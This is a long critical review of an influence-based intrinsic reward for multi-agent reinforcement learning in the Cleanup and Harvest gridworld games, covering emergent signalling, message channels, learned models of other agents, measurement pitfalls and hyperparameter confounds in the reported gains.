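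The test confirms that the reward can lead an agent to help another when helping is its most influential action. But the test was easy, because the apples are inexhaustible, so the freed agent takes nothing from its rescuer, and the game includes no equally influential way to do harm. If the special action had locked a free agent into a box, the same formula could have rewarded that too, because the KL divergence measures how much the other agent's behaviour changes, not whether that agent is better off.

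### A code made of two moves

Jaques and colleagues looked through trajectories from high-scoring runs to find out how influencers raised the score in the larger games. Their main example comes from Cleanup and has a single influencer, shown in purple. While the other agents wander around waiting for apples to grow, the purple agent stays where it is. It uses only two of its available moves, turning left on the spot and moving one square to the right, and it moves right only when it is pursuing an apple.

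This habit makes its movements informative. At step 49 the sequence runs as follows:

1. An apple lies within the purple agent's field of view but outside that of a yellow agent.
2. The purple agent moves right, towards the apple.
3. The yellow agent's network receives this action as an input before the yellow agent chooses. Because the purple agent moves only when there is an apple to pursue, its move is evidence of an apple that the yellow agent can't see.
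4. The yellow agent's action probabilities change from what they would have been on average over the purple agent's possible actions.
5. The purple agent earns a high influence reward.

The purple agent's stillness also carries information. In another moment from Cleanup, a magenta agent has been cleaning the river and can't see whether any apples have grown. The purple agent can see the whole apple patch, and it turns left. It would have moved right if there had been apples, so the magenta agent can infer that the patch is still empty. That could save the magenta agent a wasted trip, or keep it cleaning.

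Some made-up numbers show why standing still is essential to the code. Let there be an apple in the purple agent's view a fifth of the time, and let the purple agent move with probability 0.9 when there is one. The other agents' best estimate of the chance of an apple then depends on what the purple agent does the rest of the time:

| Probability of moving when there is no apple | Chance of an apple after a move | Chance of an apple after a turn |
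|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

An agent that wanders constantly doesn't reveal whether it has seen an apple, because it moves either way. If it moves only when it has seen one, each move becomes a strong signal, which gives an influencee more reason to change its plans.

The code also suits the purple agent's two rewards. The agent goes after an apple when there is one, since the apple is worth more than influence, and otherwise loses little by turning on the spot. However, moving towards an apple may attract a competitor.

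Jaques and colleagues describe the habit as a kind of binary code and compare it to the waggle dance, which honeybees use to direct others from their hive to food. They report seeing the same effect in Harvest and regard it as communication that emerged from the influence reward.

### How good the evidence for the code is

Part of the claim is well supported. The influence calculation changes only the purple agent's action, so high influence at step 49 means that the yellow agent's policy depended on that action.

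A signal can carry information that nobody uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple payoff-table games in which they could exchange messages before acting. The senders' messages came to predict their next actions, even when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In the smallest games, the statistical link between message and action was 0.20 in both cases. The link arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its messages and its actions, and it nearly vanished when each agent had separate networks for the two. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) likewise conclude that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages.

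A by-product of this sort is easy to imagine in Cleanup. Any competent apple collector moves towards apples, so its movements carry some information about them whether or not it is rewarded for influence. The purple agent is unusual because it otherwise stays still, but a single agent might learn to do this for reasons unrelated to signalling. The other agents in the same run wandered, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they had a different role as well as different rewards.

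Jaques and colleagues picked their examples from high-scoring runs and do not report how often such a code arises. They could have counted, because they trained five runs with the best settings in each game. They also do not say whether similar habits developed in the agents that acted first in the visible actions baseline, which received no reward for influence.

The baseline is worth checking because signalling by movement does not require an influence reward. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021) had three pursuers chase an evader that was at least as fast as they were. The pursuers could not send messages and earned reward only for a capture. The researchers measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action, averaged over every pair and every step of 100 test chases. It reached 0.375 bits per step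 for the trained pursuers and at most 0.15 bits for the comparison groups, which included pursuers with similar training that could not see one another. At low speeds, nearly 30% of the trained pursuers' steps had above-average influence, compared with 10 to 15% in the other groups.

One of those comparison groups revealed a weakness in the measure. Greedy pursuers run straight at the evader and ignore their teammates, yet their score rose slightly when they were much slower than the evader. All three were reacting to the same target, and for a while their separate chases formed a triangle around it. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. Agents in Cleanup could also appear to coordinate when they are only reacting to the same apples.

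A convincing test of the code would cover every trained run instead of a few chosen ones. In steps where an influencee can't see the apple patch, researchers could measure the mutual information between the influencer's action and the presence of apples there. They could compare this measure with the same one for the agents that act first in the visible actions baseline. If the influence reward produces the code, the mutual information should be clearly higher for the influencers.

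They would also need to check how the influencee responds. The influence reward reflects any change in the yellow agent's probabilities, but the code requires them to change in a particular direction. The yellow agent should become more likely to head for the unseen apple after a move to the right, and less likely after a turn to the left. During training, the influencee should not be rewarded for being influenced, because that incentive might make it respond to a signal that doesn't help it.

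To test whether the code explains the higher collective reward, researchers could replace the influencer's action, after training, with one it took at another moment. This would keep the inputs familiar but break their connection with the apples. Blanking out the action would be misleading because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the missing signal contained nothing useful. A stricter test would scramble the actions throughout training, while still calculating the influence reward from the influencees' responses to the substitutes. If the advantage over the visible actions baseline then disappeared, the information in the influencer's movements would be a likely cause of it. If the advantage remained, the reward would have to be helping in some other way.

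## Influence through messages

The purple agent had to use the same few movements both to collect apples and to signal. In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave every agent a separate channel for messages and rewarded only influence exerted through those messages. They argue that this makes influence safer, because an agent that can ignore a message will respond only if doing so helps.

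### One output for acting, one for sending

At each step, every agent takes an ordinary action and sends a symbol, which the other agents' networks receive one step later. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training. The best runs had nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

The network has two outputs, which learn from different rewards. The action output learns only from extrinsic reward. The message output learns from $\alpha e+\beta c$, the same weighted sum as before, but the influence reward $c$ now depends on the agent's last symbol:

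$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\Big[p(a_t^j\mid m_{t-1}^k,s_t^j)\,\Big\|\,p(a_t^j\mid s_t^j)\Big].$$

Here $m_{t-1}^k$ is the symbol agent $k$ sent one step earlier, and $s_t^j$ is what agent $j$ observes. The second distribution is agent $j$'s marginal policy, this time averaged over the symbols agent $k$ could have sent. Since a symbol takes effect one step later, no agent has to act first.

An agent no longer earns influence reward for its movements, so it gains nothing by getting in another agent's way. The action and message outputs are not fully separate, though, because they share earlier layers, memory and a training loss. Learning to send messages can therefore change the features that the action output relies on.

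### Why free messages usually go unused

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. Sending them doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit it to anything, and the receiver can't verify them. A speaker that gains by misleading a listener will do so. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that has spotted the only apple would gain by reporting an empty field. The listener then does better to ignore the messages, and the speaker has no reason to choose one symbol over another. In 1982, Crawford and Sobel showed that messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge, and none once those interests are far enough apart.

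In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in trained agents. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only its own value for each item. In one condition, they could not see each other's proposals and could exchange only arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. They achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 77% without communication. Agents that each received the joint reward achieved 99% with the symbols and 95% without. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports a similar failure of plain cheap talk among selfish agents in sequential social dilemmas.

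Agents with identical interests often leave the channel unused too. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that learning can get stuck with the speaker sending random symbols and the listener ignoring them. Even slight regularity in the speaker's symbols often doesn't get the listener to start paying attention.

In Cleanup, a listener cleaning the river might not be able to see the apple field. If staying at the river is worth 0.5 to it, and walking to the field is worth 1 when there are apples (30% of the time) and 0 when there are none, it should stay unless a message changes those odds enough. If a speaker sends symbol A 55% of the time when there are apples and 45% of the time when there are none, the chance of apples after an A is only 34%, so the listener should still stay. The listener gains nothing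 from the messages until the speaker's rates reach about 70% and 30%, and before then neither agent gets any reward for moving in that direction. An entropy bonus on the messages makes this harder by pulling the speaker back towards random symbols.

The influence reward can fill this gap. A partly trained network usually responds a little to any input, so some symbols will change the listener's action probabilities more than others. The speaker earns a reward for finding those symbols, even before they help any agent. But if the listener ignored the channel completely, every symbol would earn zero, so the reward can only strengthen a response that already exists.

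### Results against agents with the same channel

Jaques and colleagues compared their influence agents with a baseline that had the same two outputs but trained the message output on extrinsic reward alone. In both games, the influence agents learned faster and had a significantly higher collective reward for most of training, although they finished slightly below the agents in the first experiment.

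In Cleanup, the best setting was $\alpha=0$, so the message output received no extrinsic reward. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train an effective message policy. The result also fits the theory of cheap talk. With $\alpha=0$, the message output is rewarded only when other agents respond to its messages, so hiding apples from a rival would not increase its reward.

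In Harvest, the best setting kept extrinsic reward at full weight and gave influence a weight of 4.825. If an agent used its seven symbols equally often, it could earn an influence reward of up to $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, from a single listener by sending one symbol. After weighting, that is more than the reward for nine apples. Influence could therefore have dominated message training in Harvest as well, depending on how strongly the listeners responded.

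These are again the best runs from a random search, and they differ in more than the reward for messages. In both games, the influence agents' entropy bonus on actions was about twelve times the baseline's, whereas in the first experiment it was smaller than the baseline's. In Harvest, their initial learning rate was also less than a third of the baseline's. The result shows that the tuned method with the influence reward beats the tuned method without it, but not how much of the gain came through the messages. Jaques and colleagues addressed that question by measuring the messages.

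### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

Speaker consistency measures how closely an agent's symbols match its own actions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For one agent with actions $a$ and symbols $m$, the score is

$$\frac12\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\left(1-\frac{H(a\mid m=c)}{H_{max}}\right)+\operatorname*{mean}_{b}\left(1-\frac{H(m\mid a=b)}{H_{max}}\right)\right],$$

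where $H$ is the entropy and $H_{max}$ is its highest possible value. The first term is high if each symbol goes with one action, and the second if each action goes with one symbol. (The formula that Jaques and colleagues print adds up the terms instead of averaging them. Since they describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, they presumably averaged.) Suppose an agent cleans half the time and picks apples the other half. If it sends A on 90% of the steps when it cleans and B on 90% of the steps when it picks, it scores 0.53. An agent that sends symbols at random scores 0.

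Instantaneous coordination measures how closely one agent's behaviour matches another agent's next action. One version is the mutual information between the speaker's symbol and the listener's next action, and another uses the speaker's action instead of its symbol. Jaques and colleagues pool all steps, compute the mutual information for every pair of agents and report the highest value.

The influence agents had higher speaker consistency than the baseline agents. The baseline agents showed almost no coordination between symbols and actions, and the influence agents showed it only when Jaques and colleagues restricted the analysis to steps with at least average influence. Influence was above average on fewer than 10% of steps. They interpret this as selective listening, in which an agent acts only on messages relevant to it.

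Selective listening is plausible, but the influence reward would be uneven even without it. As with actions, a rare symbol can earn far more than a common one. Suppose a speaker sends A on 5% of steps, and the listener responds to it as strongly as the trapped agent in the earlier example responded to the open box. Each A then earns about 1.0, and each other symbol earns almost nothing. Influence is above average on only 5% of steps, even though the listener responds to every A. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how often the agents sent each symbol, which Jaques and colleagues do not report.

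The coordination in high-influence steps also results partly from how the researchers chose those steps. High influence means that the listener's action depended on the symbol, so some link between symbol and action is expected. The finding is still informative because a listener could respond strongly to A every time but in opposite ways on different occasions, which would leave the pooled measure near zero. A high value means that the same symbol tended to go with the same response.

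### Do influenced agents earn more?

Jaques and colleagues next asked whether agents benefit from being open to influence. They sampled 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds and compared how much messages influenced the agents with the agents' individual extrinsic rewards. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest ($p<0.001$ in both). They take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information.

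A correlation across training settings can't establish that listening to messages helps an agent. The learning rate, for example, may affect both whether an agent learns to collect apples and whether it learns to respond to symbols. Suppose influence and reward both average 0 in the half of the settings that train badly and 1 in the other half. Within each half, let the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.35. The correlation across all settings is then 0.67, the same as in Cleanup, even though listening doesn't help any agent in this example.

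The correlation does show that responsive agents did not generally earn less reward. If speakers had mostly exploited their listeners, the correlation would probably be negative, unless differences in training quality hid the effect. A better test, like the one suggested for the purple agent's movements, would be to feed one trained agent symbols from other moments of play and see whether its reward falls.

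### Must an influential message be useful?

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safe because a listener is free to ignore a message. Its action output learns only from extrinsic reward, so they reason that the listener will change its action only if the message helps it earn more, and that a speaker can therefore gain influence only by sending useful information.

A speaker can't keep its influence by sending signals that hurt the listener, because extrinsic reward would gradually train the listener to stop responding. But a useless response can persist if it is harmless. An agent waiting for apples loses nothing by turning left after an A and right after a B, so its training doesn't discourage the turns, and the speaker is rewarded for influencing them.

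Information that helps the listener can also hurt the group. In Harvest, an agent that follows a message to the last apple in a patch earns a reward of 1 but leaves the patch bare for everyone. The argument that messages increase the listener's own reward therefore can't by itself explain an increase in the collective reward.

The listener's freedom does not guarantee that the speaker is honest, either. In this version of the river example, the agent always takes whichever option is better on average. An honest speaker sends A when there are apples and B when there are none. Another speaker sends A whenever there are apples and also two-sevenths of the time when there are none. The table gives the average influence reward, computed with a marginal policy that weights each symbol by how often the speaker sends it.

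| Speaker | Chance of apples after A | Average influence reward | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends random symbols | 30% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Honest | 100% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gives some false alarms | 60% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

After a false alarm the listener walks to an empty field, but it should still trust A, because a 60% chance of apples is better than staying. The false alarms make the listener's movements harder to predict without the message, which increases the speaker's influence reward. The listener, however, loses two-thirds of what it gained from honest messages. Real listeners might respond less firmly to a less reliable symbol, which would reduce the speaker's incentive. Still, the example shows that a speaker's influence can increase while its messages become less useful to the listener.

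Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker has nothing to gain by lying, because their agents meet repeatedly and a liar would lose influence over time. They caution that this might not hold for agents that meet only once. Cao and colleagues similarly suspect that their selfish agents failed to communicate partly because they had no memory of earlier rounds and so could not punish a lie.

Repetition protects the listener only if the listener can detect the lies and does better by ignoring them, which is not the case in the example above. The protection also works slowly, because an ordinary policy-gradient learner doesn't account for how its lies will retrain the listener. It keeps lying until the listener has changed and the influence reward has dropped.

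### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts that researchers need to measure separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if receiving a message changes what it does. They concede that most agents with a communication channel will do both to some extent, so it is more useful to measure how much they do each.

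When Lowe and colleagues used the same payoff table in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate, because each could adapt directly to the other's habits. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, hoping to make messages worthwhile. This produced the link between message and action that remained after scrambling. The link appeared even when the researchers never trained the message output. In the smallest games it was 0.17, compared with 0.20 after normal training.

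The messages may have gone unused because they were redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict the opponent's action and found that leaving out the opponent's message barely reduced their accuracy. Both agents could see the payoffs, from which they could already infer most of what they might have learned from the message. The agents still didn't listen when given a memory of the last five rounds. The sender's messages predicted its actions about equally well with real and with scrambled messages, so repeated play alone is not enough to make agents use a channel.

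Speaker consistency compares an agent's symbols with its own actions, so it can detect only signalling. Instantaneous coordination does compare symbols with another agent's actions, but it averages over situations and can miss listening that depends on context. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker that always announces its next action truthfully and a listener that always chooses the best reply. Here is a version with two payoff tables that come up equally often:

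| Payoff table | Best reply to "I will play 1" | Best reply to "I will play 2" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |

The listener relies on the message in every round. But if the speaker announces each action half the time, each of the four combinations of message and reply occurs in a quarter of all rounds. Over all rounds, the listener plays action 1 half the time after either message, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

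Lowe and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this, which they call the causal influence of communication:

1. Generate a new payoff table and record what both agents observe.
2. For each possible symbol, record the probability that the speaker sends it, and run the listener's network with that symbol as input.
3. Compute the mutual information between the symbol and the listener's action for this table alone.
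4. Repeat for many tables and average the results.

In the example, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for each table, so the average is also 0.69. This average is the same quantity as the average influence reward for messages. The two groups developed it at about the same time, and Lowe and colleagues adopted the other group's term, causal influence.

On this measure, Lowe and colleagues' agents hardly listened at all. Changing the symbol had next to no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. (Their reported values include a constant that matches the logarithm of the number of symbols, so an agent that ignores every message scores 1.386 in the smallest games. The average there was 1.408.)

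### Which findings the critique affects

This critique applies most to the finding on speaker consistency. Jaques and colleagues' agents also choose symbols and actions from shared layers, which produced signalling as a by-product in the payoff-table games. However, their baseline agents also had shared layers and scored lower, so the by-product alone doesn't explain the difference, though the different training settings might. The higher score shows that the influence agents' symbols matched their actions more closely, but not that other agents found those symbols more meaningful.

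The near-zero coordination of the baseline agents is weak evidence too. They may have ignored one another's symbols, or they may have responded to them differently in different situations. In Cleanup, an agent at the river might reasonably respond to a symbol for "no apples" by staying there, while an agent in the field might respond by going to the river. Jaques and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by computing the baseline agents' influence on one another without rewarding them for it.

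The critique does not undermine their best evidence that agents listened to messages, because the influence reward is calculated with the kind of counterfactual intervention that Lowe and colleagues recommend. When influence was high, the listener's action probabilities depended on the symbol.

The gain in collective reward is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues accept that agents are communicating if adding a channel raises their reward, but they warn that one method can outperform another because its agents act better, even if their messages are no better. This could have happened here, since training the message output also changes layers it shares with the action output. As with the purple agent's code, scrambling the messages throughout training would show whether the gain depended on their content.

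### Later work with these measures

Later researchers adopted the measures, sometimes in different forms. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) uses the mutual information between an agent's messages and actions, divided by the average of their entropies, which makes scores comparable between agents with different numbers of symbols. The study computes the score for each agent once as a speaker and once as a listener. The score still pools situations, so the listener in the two-table example would again score zero.

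In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications. They found that speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination are fairly well established, but less common than measures of what messages mean. They call for more research on how such measures respond to changes in the task, the algorithm and the network, and they doubt that a higher score is always better. They credit Jaques and colleagues with a formula for speaker consistency that compares a message with the speaker's whole history, but the original formula compares it only with the speaker's action. Two papers may therefore use the same name for scores that measure different things.

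Peters and colleagues also describe the message effect, a measure by Bouchacourt and Baroni that has the same form as the influence reward. The message effect counts changes in the other agent's next message as well as its next action, so it can detect a reply that the original reward would miss.

Eccles and colleagues used signalling and listening as training objectives for agents that share all rewards. The speaker learns to send different messages in different situations. Simply maximising the mutual information between its messages and its history led to poor solutions, so they encouraged variety in its messages overall and aimed for moderate randomness in each situation, typically half the maximum. The listener learns to act differently from how it would without messages. They also counted the effect of all the speaker's earlier messages on an action, whereas the influence reward counts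 only the last symbol's effect, so it can't credit a message that takes several symbols.

Eccles and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, a speaker and a listener each saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum. In the other, agents searched a grid for treasure. The added objectives made communication easier to learn in the first task and made it appear more consistently in the second. But they warn that most ways of making actions depend on messages are actively unhelpful, especially before the speaker has developed a good code. They use the objectives only to get agents to start using the channel, and rely on the shared reward to make the messages useful.

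Jaques and colleagues' argument depends on the listener being free to ignore useless messages, but rewarding the listener for responding gives it a reason to act on them anyway. Rewarding the listener does have a practical advantage, because it can use its own network to work out how it would have acted without the messages. A speaker rewarded for influence needs the listener's policy, which it would have to estimate if the agents were trained independently.

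## Influence estimated from a learned model of the others

To calculate influence through actions or messages, the training program had to run the other agents' networks. Jaques and colleagues consider this unrealistic for likely applications such as self-driving cars, which many organisations with different aims will build. One company's car can observe another's car braking, but it can't read the program that controls the braking. In their third experiment, each agent therefore learns to predict the others' actions by observing their behaviour, and uses the predictions to estimate its own influence.

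### How the model learns

In each agent's network, a single convolutional layer processes the agent's view of the grid and feeds two branches, each with its own layers and memory. One branch chooses the agent's actions. The other, the model of other agents (MOA), takes the agent's view and all agents' latest actions, and outputs probabilities for every other agent's next action.

The MOA learns from what the others then do. Its loss at each step is the cross-entropy,

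$$L=-\sum_{j\neq k}\log\hat p(a_{t+1}^j\mid a_t,s_t^k),$$

where $a_t$ stands for all the agents' actions at step $t$, $s_t^k$ is what agent $k$ observes, and $\hat p$ is the MOA's prediction. If the MOA gave a probability of 0.9 to the action that another agent took, the loss from that agent is 0.11. If it gave 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The training program multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the ordinary A3C loss.

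The MOA can learn the probabilities of other agents' actions by seeing only the actions they take. Suppose another agent goes up 70% of the time in situations that look the same to the MOA. The average loss is lowest when the MOA assigns going up a probability of 0.7, so it can approximate the agent's policy without access to it. However, the other agents are learning too, so their policies keep changing.

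### From a prediction to a reward

Agent $k$ runs the MOA with the action it took and again with each action it could have taken. It then compares the conditional and marginal policies as before, using predictions in place of the real policies:

$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\in V_t^k}D_{KL}\Big[\hat p(a_{t+1}^j\mid a_t^k,x_t^k)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a}\hat p(a_{t+1}^j\mid\tilde a,x_t^k)\,\pi^k(\tilde a)\Big].$$

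Here $V_t^k$ is the set of agents that agent $k$ can see, and $x_t^k$ is everything else the MOA takes as input. The weights $\pi^k$ are agent $k$'s own action probabilities. These are the natural weights because agent $k$ doesn't know what the others have observed. But using them changes which actions earn a reward.

The purple agent's code from Cleanup shows the difference. As before, let there be an apple in its view a fifth of the time, and let it move with probability 0.9 when there is one and 0.05 when there isn't. Suppose a yellow agent that can't see the apples heads for the field with probability 0.8 after a move and 0.1 after a turn. The influence reward for a move is then:

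| When the purple agent moves | Weights based on what the yellow agent knows | Weights from the purple agent's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| There is an apple | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| There is no apple | 0.65 | 1.13 |

With weights from its own policy, the purple agent earns almost nothing for an honest signal and far more for a false alarm, which its policy rarely produces. The purple agent would still go after apples for the reward they give, and a yellow agent that kept finding an empty field would gradually stop responding. But this version of the reward does little to encourage the signaling code that Jaques and colleagues found in their first experiment, and they do not report whether that code appeared again.

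### Effects one step later

The MOA predicts how an action at one step affects the other agents' actions at the next. As with messages, this delay lets every agent both influence others and be influenced by them. The agent computes the reward from predicted probabilities, so it doesn't have to wait for the others to react.

The agents no longer need access to one another's networks or rewards, but they still need one another's last actions, which each agent's policy also takes as an input. In a game where each agent sees only part of the map, this input can contain information the agent could not have gathered itself.

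The delay also lets an agent influence another by changing the game before the other responds. In the basic version, the calculation held the other agent's observation constant, so an action could affect that agent only through the direct input. With the delay, if agent $k$ eats the apple that agent $j$ was walking towards, agent $j$ will probably turn elsewhere, and agent $k$ earns an influence reward for the change. Agent $j$ can't ignore the missing apple as it could ignore a message. Blocking a path or firing the fining beam could earn a reward in the same way.

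To predict such reactions, the MOA has to learn how the game changes from one step to the next and something about what the other agents remember. Effects beyond the next step still earn no reward. Jaques and colleagues mention a related method, LOLA, in which an agent models how its policy affects the other agents' learning. The MOA doesn't predict this effect.

### The causal diagram

Because the MOA learns from observed behaviour, two agents' reactions to the same apples could register as influence. Suppose a field has apples half the time, and both agents can see whether it does. Each heads there with probability 0.9 when there are apples and 0.1 when there are none, regardless of what the other does. After the first agent heads for the field, the second does so 82% of the time, compared with 50% overall. A predictor given only their actions would still give the first agent an influence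 reward of 0.22.

A causal diagram makes the problem easier to locate. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The state of the game, $s_t$, affects what agent $k$ observes and therefore what it does. It also affects the next state, and through that what agent $j$ observes and does:

$$a_t^k\leftarrow s_t^k\leftarrow s_t\rightarrow s_{t+1}\rightarrow s_{t+1}^j\rightarrow a_{t+1}^j.$$

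This is a back-door path, a connection between the two actions that starts with an arrow pointing into agent $k$'s action. It can make the actions correlated even if neither affects the other. To measure influence, the calculation has to block every such path.

Jaques and colleagues give two reasons why the game state does not distort their estimate. One is that the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and agent $j$'s next memory are colliders. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path both point into, and it blocks that path unless the calculation holds it fixed. This argument seems to be mistaken. On the path above, one arrow enters $s_{t+1}$ and another leaves it, so it is not a collider there and does not block the path. It is a collider on paths such as $a_t^k\rightarrow s_{t+1}\leftarrow s_t$, but those start with an arrow out of agent $k$'s action, so they are not back-door paths.

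The paper's other, better reason is that the MOA takes agent $k$'s observation, $s_t^k$, as an input, and this observation lies on the back-door path. In the example, if the predictor's input shows whether there are apples, it assigns the same probabilities to the second agent's actions whatever the first agent does, so the influence reward is zero.

This works because an agent draws its action at random from its policy. Across moments when agent $k$ has the same inputs, chance alone decides whether it moves or stays, as in a randomised experiment. If agent $j$ then behaves differently after agent $k$ moves than after it stays, agent $k$'s action must have caused the difference. Agent $k$ doesn't need to know what agent $j$ has seen, because information that only agent $j$ has can't have affected agent $k$'s choice.

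The argument holds only if the MOA conditions on everything that affected agent $k$'s choice. Jaques and colleagues say that the current observation would be enough, but their agents also have memory. An agent might see apples, turn away and then walk back to them. Its current view doesn't show why it is walking there, and another agent may be heading for the same apples. Their diagram also lists agent $k$'s memory and agent $j$'s last action among the MOA's inputs, and the memory is necessary. If the MOA relies on its own memory layers instead, as the description of the network suggests, those layers must retain whatever past information the policy used.

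Even a perfect MOA gives a different measure of influence from the basic version, because an agent doesn't know what the others observe or remember and can only average over the possibilities. In the earlier example, an agent responded to a move in opposite ways in two equally common situations, and the basic version gave a reward of 0.69 for moving. An influencer that couldn't tell the situations apart would predict no effect and receive no reward.

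### Actions that are rarely taken

The MOA's training data contains others' responses only to actions its agent has taken. An agent that takes an action 1% of the time takes it about ten times in a 1,000-step episode, each time in a different situation. To predict the response to that action in a new situation, the MOA has to generalise from those few examples or from responses to other actions. If the agent never takes the action, the prediction can't be checked against the training data, however much there is.

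Such errors make little difference when the agent takes a common action, because the marginal policy gives the rare action a weight of only 0.01, but they matter when it takes the rare one. Suppose another agent goes up half the time whatever the influencer does, but the MOA wrongly predicts that it will go up 90% of the time after the rare action. The influencer then earns a reward of 0.36 for taking that action, even though it has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative, so when an action has no effect, errors in either direction can only add reward.

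Errors of this kind may correct themselves. An agent that receives a reward of 0.36 for an action will take it more often, which gives the MOA more examples of the real response. The prediction then improves and the false reward disappears. Until then, the influence reward works like a bonus for trying actions whose effects the agent can't yet predict, which could help learning for reasons unrelated to influence.

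Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model gives noisy estimates of influence. They had the other agents' networks, so they could have measured the error by running the game forward one step with a different action, but they do not report doing so.

### Payment only for agents in view

To limit prediction errors, Jaques and colleagues reward an agent only for influencing agents within its field of view, where they say its predictions are more accurate. In their first two experiments, an agent could also receive the reward for influencing agents it couldn't see.

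Jaques and colleagues recognise that rewarding influence only over agents in view could encourage agents to stay close together. Each extra agent in view can add to the influence reward and can't reduce it, so an agent earns more by staying near others whenever they respond even slightly to its actions, or whenever its model of other agents (MOA) wrongly predicts that they will. They consider this acceptable because people also like to be near one another, but whether staying close helps the group depends on the game.

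In Cleanup, an agent that goes to the river alone gets no influence reward until another agent comes into view. The rule therefore discourages cleaning when the others are in the apple field, though it could encourage cleaning when others are already at the river. In Harvest, agents do best when they spread out, because a crowd quickly strips a patch. Of the three versions, this one had the highest collective reward in Cleanup and the lowest in Harvest. Crowding could be part of the reason, but the versions differ in too many other ways to be sure.

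### Prediction without an influence reward

Learning to predict others might help an agent even without an influence reward. The policy doesn't receive the MOA's predictions, but it shares the convolutional layer with the MOA. If that layer learns to detect where other agents are and which way they face, it may also help the policy choose better actions.

Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that learned to predict one another and had the same network as the influence-rewarded agents, but earned no influence reward. These agents collected more reward than plain A3C agents in both games. The influence-rewarded agents did consistently better still, so prediction alone doesn't account for the whole gain.

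Some of the improvement over A3C may come from seeing the others' actions rather than from predicting them. Unlike plain A3C agents, the prediction-only agents received the others' last actions as an input. In the first experiment, seeing others' actions had already raised the collective reward.

As in the earlier experiments, the best settings also differed between the groups:

| Setting | Cleanup, prediction only | Cleanup, influence | Harvest, prediction only | Harvest, influence |
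|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence weight | 0 | 0.620 | 0 | 2.521 |
| Weight of the prediction loss | 1.312 | 15.007 | 1.711 | 10.911 |
| MOA learns only from agents in view | no | yes | no | yes |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.00176 | 0.00176 | 0.00495 | 0.00223 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00123 | 0.00123 | 0.00206 | 0.00120 |

Cleanup gives the cleaner comparison, because the two groups had the same entropy bonus and learning rate. But the prediction loss was weighted more heavily in the influence group than in the prediction-only group, by a factor of about eleven in Cleanup and about six in Harvest. A higher weight should make the MOA more accurate and so improve the estimate of influence. It also increases the effect of prediction on the shared layer, and the prediction-only group was supposed to isolate the benefit of that effect. The random search covered this weight for both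 groups and found that a low value worked best for prediction alone, which is some evidence that a high value would not have helped that group. Running the influence group's settings with the influence weight at zero would have tested this directly.

The influence reward also reached its full weight at very different times in the two games. If the listed values are again in millions of steps, this took 40 million steps in Cleanup and 226 million in Harvest, about three-quarters of the way through training. For most of a Harvest run, the agents would therefore have learned with a weaker influence reward than the table suggests. Such careful tuning may matter in practice, since *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a Utrecht University thesis, used PPO without tuning and found no conclusive benefit from intrinsic rewards in these games.

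The comparison also can't show whether the gain came from rewarding influence or from keeping agents close together, because the prediction-only agents received no reward for staying near others. Another group could receive a fixed reward for each agent in view, equal to the average influence reward per visible agent. If that group did as well as the influence group, the gain would have come from staying together, and the agents would not have needed to estimate their influence.

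## How large the reported gains were

Every version of the influence reward achieved a higher final collective reward than plain A3C in both games, but the margins varied widely. Jaques and colleagues list these results next to two scores from earlier work on inequity aversion, an intrinsic reward that penalises unequal outcomes. The last two columns show each score divided by the A3C score for the same game.

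| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest | Cleanup, multiple of A3C | Harvest, multiple of A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

These scores are probably totals for a whole episode, averaged over the end of training. Jaques and colleagues describe them as rewards over the last 50 "agent steps", but that can't mean 50 steps of play, because five agents that each picked an apple at every step would collect only 250. If the scores are episode totals and fines are ignored, an agent in Harvest picked an apple about every ten steps under plain A3C and about every five with influence through actions.

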